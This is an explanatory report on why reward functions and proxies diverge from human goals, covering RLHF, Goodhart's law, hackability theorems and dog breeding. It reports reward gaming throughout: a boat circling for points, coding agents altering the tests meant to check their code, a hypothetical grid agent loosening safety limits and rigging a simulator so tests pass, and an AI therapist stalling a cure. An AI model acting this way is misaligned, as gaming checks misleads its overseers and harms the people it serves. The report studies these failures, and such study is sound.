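# Why it is hard to specify a reward that stays aligned with human interests

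## What is a reward, and what would it mean for one to match a person's interests?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, without being shown the right answer, and receives a number, called the reward, for how well it did. Training then adjusts the system to do more of whatever earned high rewards. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and poker, to control cooling in data centres and, more recently, to adjust the language models behind chatbots.

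Somebody has to choose the reward, and more training produces more of whatever that number measures. If it measures something merely similar to what people want, the result can be very different from what they want. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how AI systems come to pursue goals nobody intended and how to prevent it.

### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle:

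1. The system observes its situation: the pieces on a board, the picture from a car's camera, the text a user has typed.
2. It acts. Its way of choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers.
3. The *reward function*, a rule the designers picked, turns what happened into a number.
4. The training algorithm changes the policy slightly, so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more likely and behaviour with low numbers less likely. Then the cycle starts again.

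The quantity that training pushes up is the total over a whole attempt, which researchers call the *return*: G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T for an attempt with T rewards. Luck affects any single attempt, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest *expected return*, the average of G over many attempts. (Many algorithms also count later rewards for a little less than early ones.)

People who design rewards often forget about the return, which is the total reward the system collects. Brad Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a grid where the system should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. One reward function gives −1 for every step until the system arrives, so the shortest path has the highest return. Another, which sounds like the same instruction, gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Under this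 one, the system earns another point each time it steps back and then forward again, so it gets the highest return by never arriving.

### Where a language model's rewards come from

Language models fit the same cycle, with the user's prompt as the situation and the model's answer as the action. But there is no built-in score, so developers have to create one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three ways to do this: human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics.

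In training with human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that a rater would pick one over the other: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a one-point gap means the higher-scored answer has about a 73 percent chance of being picked. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. Training a language model against it is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective as the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from the version it started from.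 Some developers replace the human raters with another AI model.

Automatic checks need no rater. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs tests on code the model wrote, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Most requests to chatbots have no such check.

Rubrics are meant for those other requests. A rubric is a list of criteria, and another language model judges whether an answer meets each one. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on training models to grade essays, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the feedback on an essay meets the first and the last, the reward is 4/6, or about 0.67.

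Developers mix these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, a reward model that compares pairs of answers where no check exists, and a rubric judge for research reports. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a rubric score with a pass-or-fail check, weighted nine to one. Its developers included the check to limit *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high reward but does badly at what people wanted.

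Knox cautions that the "reward function" in RLHF is not a reward function in the usual sense, but training still pushes the model to score higher on it. This causes problems because all of these scores are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what the developers want. Raters can approve a wrong answer, and code can pass its tests but fail in use. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation.

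### When a reward matches

A reward function ranks outcomes from the highest return to the lowest, and people have their own rankings. Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned when its ranking matches that of the person it is supposed to serve. He requires the two rankings to agree on gambles as well as on certain outcomes, which is the demanding part of the definition. Hardly any action has a certain result, so choosing a policy nearly always means choosing a gamble.

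In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give a self-driving car a return of 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. They then add a gamble in which the car has a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing.

| Outcome | Return | Place by return | Place in a sensible person's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
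| 90% arrive, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The reward ranks the three plain outcomes correctly. But the gamble has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked, so training on this reward would favour a car that crashes on one trip in ten over one that stays parked.

The size of the numbers causes the error. If c is the chance of a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10(1 − c) = 50c, which gives c = 1/6. Driving has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. Suppose the passengers would accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips. Then the penalty for a crash has to be about a million points if an arrival is worth ten. Any negative number would have ranked the crash last, so a designer who checks only the ranking of outcomes,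 without considering their probabilities, won't notice the error.

Researchers have made this mistake in their own work. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, nine of them in enough detail to calculate returns. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to a car that stayed parked. This can happen if, for example, each stretch of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets 3, while a parked car gets 0. The other two reward functions passed that test but failed when the crash was only a risk. Even the strictest of the nine would have favored driving over staying parked for a car that crashed some 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The drunk teenager's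 crash rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is large enough that a sizable error wouldn't change the conclusion. One of the nine also came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

A lenient crash penalty may be useful early in training, when the car drives badly and a severe penalty may simply teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to know the true value and keep it separate from the numbers that only help the system learn. In the papers Knox and colleagues studied most closely, none of the teams that had mixed such learning aids into the reward said which parts were the aids.

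A reward can also match a person's preferences only partly. Muslimani and colleagues score the agreement between the two from −1 (every comparison reversed) to 1 (every comparison the same). When there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. The table above has six pairs and one disagreement, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In a study with 11 practitioners, people who could see this score had a 41 percent higher success rate at picking reward functions that led to good behaviour. That is encouraging for such a simple tool, though the study was small. However, the score counts every disagreement equally, even one that puts a dangerous car on the road, as the one in the table does. It also covers only the comparisons someone has thought to make.

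### Asked for, wanted, and good for

So far we have treated "the person" as one individual with a settled order of preferences. But Knox and colleagues say a self-driving car's reward should reflect the interests of passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators, and they expect the right weights for these interests to differ between regions.

Even a single user may ask for one thing, want another, and benefit from a third. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a plan to lose ten kilos before his wedding next month. He probably wants to look and feel well on the day, and he doesn't want to faint during the ceremony, though he didn't mention it. A slower plan, or no diet at all, may be better for him. He might reject that advice today and be glad of it in a year, or he might never agree with it.

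Each of these would need a different reward. A program could check that the plan adds up to ten kilos. The man's rating of the answer would better reflect what he wants, at least at that moment. His health a year later would be a better measure of what was good for him, but developers don't have that measurement when they train the model.

Even a careful user may ask for something other than what they want. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of reward design to users having only an implicit understanding of their own objective. The introductory text *AI Safety 101 : Reward Misspecification* goes further, claiming that fully expressing the intention behind a request would require conveying all human values and their cultural context. That seems too strong for a request to sort a list of names, but about right for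 the wedding diet, since an adequate answer depends on what the man thinks about health, vanity, risk and his future wife's opinion.

Knox's definition compares the reward with a person's preferences, whatever they are, so a reward could match those preferences perfectly and still be bad for the person. This report uses two terms to separate what people want from what is good for them. The *intended goal* is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Wellbeing* is how well a person's life goes for that person.

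### The boat that never finished

A *misspecified reward* is a reward function that ranks some outcomes differently from the intended goal. The best-known example comes from the AI company OpenAI. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a system the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game's score, however, comes from hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

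The system found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The system did not need to finish the race to score, on average, 20 percent higher than human players.

By the definition above, the score ranked circling in the lagoon above finishing the race, while any human player would rank them the other way round. The score was still a reasonable choice, since it had presumably worked well enough for people, who came to the game already intending to race. Hard training on the score then broke the connection between scoring well and racing. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Examples in language models include padded answers and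 flattery.

### A wrong reward, or a wrong lesson from a right one

A system can also learn the wrong aim when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same rewards throughout training, and the system had learned to run to the right.

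In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns an aim that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the system kept following it, even though it could see the repeated penalties it was receiving.

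In simple cases, you can tell the two failures apart by checking the reward during the bad behaviour. The boat in the lagoon scored higher than human players, so the reward was wrong. The follower among the spheres was losing points, so the reward was right and the system had learned the wrong thing from it. The failures are harder to tell apart in a language model, because the reward model is itself a trained network and may have learned the wrong thing from its raters.

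The remedies also differ. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because the two aims earned different rewards in those levels. More training would not have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, because the score itself favoured circling. The following pages are about this second kind of failure, the misspecified reward.

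## Why does a proxy stop tracking the goal once it is optimised?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy. The better-known wording, about measures that become targets, comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits in British universities. Both versions describe what happens without explaining why. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

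- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so the highest scores also tend to have lucky errors. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will end up with some tall people who can't play.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range, but not far outside it. Someone who walks 8,000 steps a day is probably healthier than someone who walks 2,000, but 80,000 steps a day would injure most people.
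- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together only because something else causes both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. Making an answer longer doesn't make it better.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims manipulates the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants in order to look more selective and raise their ratings.

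All four tend to get worse with more *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard training or search pushes the reward up. But they need different remedies. For example, averaging several raters' opinions reduces random error, but if all the raters like long answers, the average will still favour padding.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

As an example of the regressional case, suppose a developer generates many answers to the same question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Let V be how good an answer really is and E the reward model's error. The developer sees only the proxy, U = V + E. Assume V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

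An answer's score u is the sum of its quality, V, and luck, E. V and E have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the score, however high it is. The expected quality of an answer that scores u is therefore u/2.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. U has a standard deviation of √2, compared with 1 for V, so the highest U among 1,000 answers is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. The expected V of that answer is half as much, about 2.3. A developer who could see V directly would have found an answer with a V of about 3.2.

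So the developer gets an answer that is worse than its score suggests and worse than the best available, but still much better than a random answer, which is worth 0 on average. More searching still helps. The best of a million answers scores about 6.9 and has an expected V of about 3.4. If all errors were like this, Goodhart's law would make optimisation less useful than the scores suggest, but not very dangerous.

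The expected V also depends on the size of the error. In general, it equals u multiplied by V's share of the variance of U. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, this share would drop from a half to a tenth, and the best of 1,000 answers would be worth only about 1.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, since the developer can use Bayes' rule to expect u/2 instead of u. This makes the developer's expectation more realistic but doesn't change the choice here, because halving every score leaves the same answer on top. The correction could change the choice if some answers had noisier scores than others.

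### When the errors have heavy tails

A normal error is very unlikely to reach 5 and practically never reaches 40. Some other distributions have *heavy tails*: the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that V is still normal, but the error is always at least 1 and the chance of it exceeding x is 1/x². One answer in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000.

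Under these assumptions, an answer that scores 4 has an expected V of about 1, but an answer that scores 40 has an expected V of less than 0.1. A V near 40 is practically impossible, so a score of 40 has to come from a large error. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the highest score is typically around 40. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gained 2.3 points of real quality with normal errors, but it now gains almost nothing, and the developer would do better to pick an answer that scores 4.

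El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a general form of this model. They find that Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, as in the example.

RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant as a defence against errors in the reward model. Developers measure the drift by the *KL divergence*. If P(x) is the probability that the new model gives to an output x, and Q(x) the probability that the starting model gave it, then

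KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The penalty is β times this divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. It is meant to keep the language model close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where the reward model should be fairly accurate.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting KL divergence from the starting model need not work when the errors have heavy tails. A model can raise its average score while staying close to the starting model by very rarely producing outputs with enormous errors. If the chance of a score above x is about 1/x², the starting model scores above a million on about one output in a trillion. Suppose the new model does so on one output in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 points to the average score, because a million divided by 100,000 is 10. But the KL divergence is only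 about 0.00015, since the two models behave alike 99,999 times out of 100,000.

In a less extreme version, one output in 100 would score above 1,000. That also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is about 0.08, more than 500 times as large as in the more extreme version. So the penalty is smallest for the rarest and most extreme hacks. V doesn't change, because the extra outputs' high scores come from error.

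When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting model, yet their true value is no higher than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty on divergence raises the true value without limit.

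Even if a bad policy exists, training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which could still bring real improvement. A cap on the reward would also rule out catastrophic Goodhart.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 chatbot texts with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with extreme scores. A chatbot that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a divergence of about 13. So heavy tails were probably not a serious problem for these two models.

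This is only partly reassuring, because two reward models are a small sample and the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF succeeds.

### Two experiments from 2022

In a real chatbot, it is expensive to check whether a rising score still means better answers, because people have to judge the answers. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would choose. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

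The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues did this in two ways, by picking the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning, and simple formulas fitted the gold score in both cases. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

- best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

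Here α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the harm builds up (this β is not the penalty strength from above). In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models generally allowed more improvement before the decline. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score for a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training earlier.

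Under independent normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected V, so some other mechanism must have contributed to this fall. It was probably not deliberate manipulation, because Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for that. They warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of it. The gold model was also a trained network, so the experiment only shows how a proxy diverges from a larger model's judgement. People's judgement may behave differently.

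Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar management and an Atari game. They kept each reward the same and made the system more capable by changing the size of its network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations.

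In one traffic task, the intended goal was short journeys and the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Weaker systems helped cars merge onto the motorway. A larger network learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could go fast. The few stationary cars hardly affected the average speed, but their journeys became very long.

Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings Pan and colleagues tested. They also describe cases where the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward suddenly drops while the proxy keeps rising. A designer who tested only a weaker system, from before the drop, would have seen only good behaviour. The other four flawed rewards did not lead to hacking, so a misspecified reward is not always harmful, at least at the capabilities Pan and colleagues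 tried.

Later research has mostly focused on remedies. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and co-authors (2024) found cases where penalising changes in a system's actions was ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in the situations it reaches instead. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty has the same weakness when it is applied to those situations. Other researchers have studied rules for stopping optimisation early, or trained against several reward models at once. The problem has spread from simulations to working software, where coding agents have altered the tests meant to check their code.

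### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

A designer might accept that a proxy will be imperfect and still hope for one that can do no harm. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no two available policies are like this, the pair is unhackable. Ties are harmless under this definition, so an unhackable proxy can ignore some of the differences that matter to the designer.

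One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. If one set of rooms has a higher proxy score than another, it contains at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. The other set can make up for that only with the kitchen, which is worth the same as each other room, so its true value can't be higher.

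The proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also decide at random whether to clean a room. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though the owner would prefer the second, so the two rewards are now a hackable pair.

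The main theorem generalises this to any environment with a finite number of states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. It assumes that the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that the probabilities of a policy's actions can vary a little in every direction. Under this assumption, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so gives no information about which policy is better.

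This is because the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function behaves like an evenly sloping surface. If two of these surfaces slope in different directions, there is always a small step that goes up on one and down on the other.

The theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. It also covers the smaller set of policies whose return is within a small margin of the best, and the set of policies that are almost deterministic. So neither training a system until it is nearly optimal nor limiting its randomness is enough to guarantee that the proxy keeps tracking the goal.

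The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is informative and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the designer still has to find it. In the cleaning example, a slight change in what the rooms are worth can make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable if the kitchen is really worth 2 and the other rooms 1 and 1.5. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth less.

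Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so the negative result seems to be the relevant one for them. It implies that some change in policy could exploit almost any proxy that falls short of Knox's perfect alignment, where the reward ranks every gamble as the person does.

How worrying this is depends on how likely training is to find such a change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts disagreements over tiny differences in reward and over policies that training would never produce. For instance, a dishwashing robot's reward would rank a policy that ended climate change but left the dishes dirty below one that washed them. That makes the reward hackable, but the disagreement is no cause for worry because training would never produce a dishwashing robot that could end climate change. Skalse and colleagues say that a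 hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the trained policy before relying on it.

### Rewarding a step on the way

Designers often reward progress as well as success, because a system that gets no reward until it succeeds may take a very long time to learn anything. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that even a small reward for progress can ruin the result.

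Marklund and colleagues' example has three states. The system spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to a preparatory state, where the reward is −1, and then to the goal, where the reward is a large number M, before returning to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the preparatory state indefinitely. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step.

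Take M = 100, and suppose that it takes 98 steps on average to get out of the ordinary state. A full round then lasts 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer thinks of the preparatory state as a good sign and gives it +5 instead of −1:

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the goal | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Stay in the preparatory state | 5 | −1 |

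A system that maximises the proxy will enter the preparatory state and never leave. No policy in this environment has a lower true reward. The bonus here is 5, but anything above about 1.01 would have the same effect, even though the goal is worth 100.

Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's mistake as confusing a state's reward with its *value*, which is how much reward the system can expect from that state onwards. The preparatory state has a low reward and a high value, because it leads to the goal. They consider proxies that blend the two:

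proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

With the numbers above, a β of just over 2 percent is enough to make the system stop at the preparatory state. Their theorem shows that any fixed degree of blending, however slight, does the same once M is large enough and the ordinary state is slow enough to leave.

The same thing can happen when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of a system will usually prefer the one that seems to be leading to a good outcome, but the standard method assumes they judge only what happened in each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, then with enough data the method learns the value and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

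Researchers have seen something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The reward for climbing was high, and the system could stay on the ladder forever, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Real treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success might keep asking for one minute, since a cured patient would stop coming.

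In these examples, the system can reach the real goal only rarely, but it can easily repeat an intermediate step that is worth little in itself. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever both conditions hold, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also expect rewards learned in practice to be messier than a simple blend of reward and value.

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. In the simplest form of their method, the system loses as many points for going backwards as it gained for going forwards, so stepping back and forth in the grid from Knox's lecture would earn nothing. This works for rewards that designers add on purpose, but helps less with a learned reward, where nobody knows how much of the score is for progress.

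### More capable systems

Pan and colleagues found that some systems behaved worse as they became more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this becomes normal, and catastrophic, once systems are capable enough. Their argument applies to rewards that judge a system only by outcomes, such as a reward for curing a disease by whatever means, but not to training a system to copy what doctors do.

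Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two reference points. The first is the result of behaviour unrelated to either the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the result when an extremely capable system maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. This is probably much worse, because the system would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula, and people can live only in a world arranged in rather particular ways.

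*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses what would happen with no AI system at all as its upper reference point. An AI system can do worse than that without causing a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy has to contain if a highly capable system is to stay above the threshold:

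information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the single most achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of maximising an unrelated reward, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. D appears because the designer has to identify acceptable outcomes. The factor 1/p appears because any given outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer also needs a great many alternatives.

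Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, that maximising an unrelated reward achieves about 0.001, and that p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far too much to write by hand, but a company could collect it. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and how alarming the theorem is depends on which figures are used.

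It also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the system knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, and that whether an outcome is possible is unrelated to whether it is desirable. It assumes that the designer fixes the reward in advance and can't correct it later. Most importantly, it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the system can't infer anything about an outcome from learning that an almost identical one is terrible.

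That last assumption is plainly false of people's preferences, as Marklund and colleagues recognise. They prove a second version in which the system can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. They argue that the minimum would still be huge, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If some outcomes in a group are possible when others aren't, the system has a better chance of reaching some outcome in the group than of reaching any particular one, so the minimum falls. The theorem therefore makes a real worry precise, but it does not show how much information an actual AI system would need.

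In their electricity grid example, a company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could therefore loosen the limits and then change the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages would fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise. An incompetent agent couldn't do this because it would struggle to get any code change accepted. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but there would be too many others to list in advance.

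The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer can supply only a little information, there is a proxy that, when optimised to a limited degree, makes the system do better than the useless but harmless behaviour. This holds provided that, among the policies that look equally good without any information, some sometimes turn out better than others. Optimising without limit leads to catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues add that companies usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer changes. Such a system may not be maximising its reward, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it is safe.

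### How hard to push

People use proxies because the real goal is often too hard to measure, and because moderate effort to improve a sensible proxy often makes things better. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that these are good reasons, and argues that proxies stop tracking the goal when people maximise a fixed proxy without ever stopping.

In one of his examples, a society values the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below 0. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the society maximises happiness alone and ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

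Whether this was a mistake depends on where the society started. If it had 3 of each, its total fell from 6 to 4.25. If it had 2 of each, its total rose from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the wrong thing was better than doing nothing. Neth uses this to criticise an earlier proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) about rewards that leave out some of what matters. The proof guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall low enough and there is no limit to how bad things can get. Neth finds the second condition implausible.

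He proposes a different condition. Suppose something the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present. Then maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now, because it drives everything the proxy leaves out down to the minimum. The condition holds for the society that starts with 3 of each, but not for the one that starts with 2. It seems plausible for much of what people care about, since few would give up all beauty for any achievable amount of happiness. But we can't infer from it how soon the decline begins, and a proxy might do a lot of good before then.

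A proxy can also be the better choice when replacing it would lose more value than it gains. In the example, maximising happiness alone leaves the society 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 below the best possible state. If finding out how to measure and maximise the true total would use up more than 2.39 of value, the society should stay with the proxy.

Neth's most practical suggestion is to optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, not an exact measure of what matters. Even that can be hard to get, because the harm may appear years later or have an unrelated cause. With an AI system, the method also assumes that people can still switch the system off.

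## What does dog breeding show about selecting for a proxy?

People optimised proxies long before computers. A dog breeder who wants good puppies chooses the parents by something he can see, such as the shape of the head, and later chooses among the puppies in the same way. Britain's Kennel Club, the first of its kind, was founded in 1873, so pedigree breeding has about 150 years of results. Geneticists also have formulas for how this kind of selection affects traits that nobody was selecting for.

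### How selecting one trait changes another

The basic formula is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in a trait, from 0 to 1, that comes from genetic effects parents pass on to their offspring. R is the change in the next generation. If the chosen parents have muzzles 2 cm shorter than average and the heritability is 0.5, the puppies' muzzles will be about 1 cm shorter than the old average.

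To compare traits, geneticists express S in standard deviations and call it the *selection intensity*, i. For a normally distributed trait, i depends only on the fraction of dogs the breeder selects. Breeding from the top half gives an i of about 0.80, and breeding from the top 5% gives about 2.06.

Selecting for one trait, X, can also change a trait Y that the breeder ignores. This is a *correlated response*, and its size in standard deviations of Y is

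CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G

Here h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The *genetic correlation*, r_G, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the genes that raise X also tend to raise Y, and negative if they tend to lower Y.

Each factor describes one step in how selecting for X changes Y. The breeder picks dogs that look extreme in X, and h_X measures how well a dog's looks reflect its genes for X. Then r_G determines how much of the genetic change in X carries over to Y, and h_Y determines how much of the change in the genes for Y shows up in the dogs.

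Suppose a breeder selects the 5% of dogs with the shortest muzzles. The following values are invented: a heritability of 0.5 for a short muzzle, 0.3 for easy breathing, and a genetic correlation of −0.4 between them. In one generation,

- the muzzle gets shorter by 2.06 × 0.5 = 1.03 standard deviations
- breathing changes by 2.06 × √0.5 × √0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.32 standard deviations.

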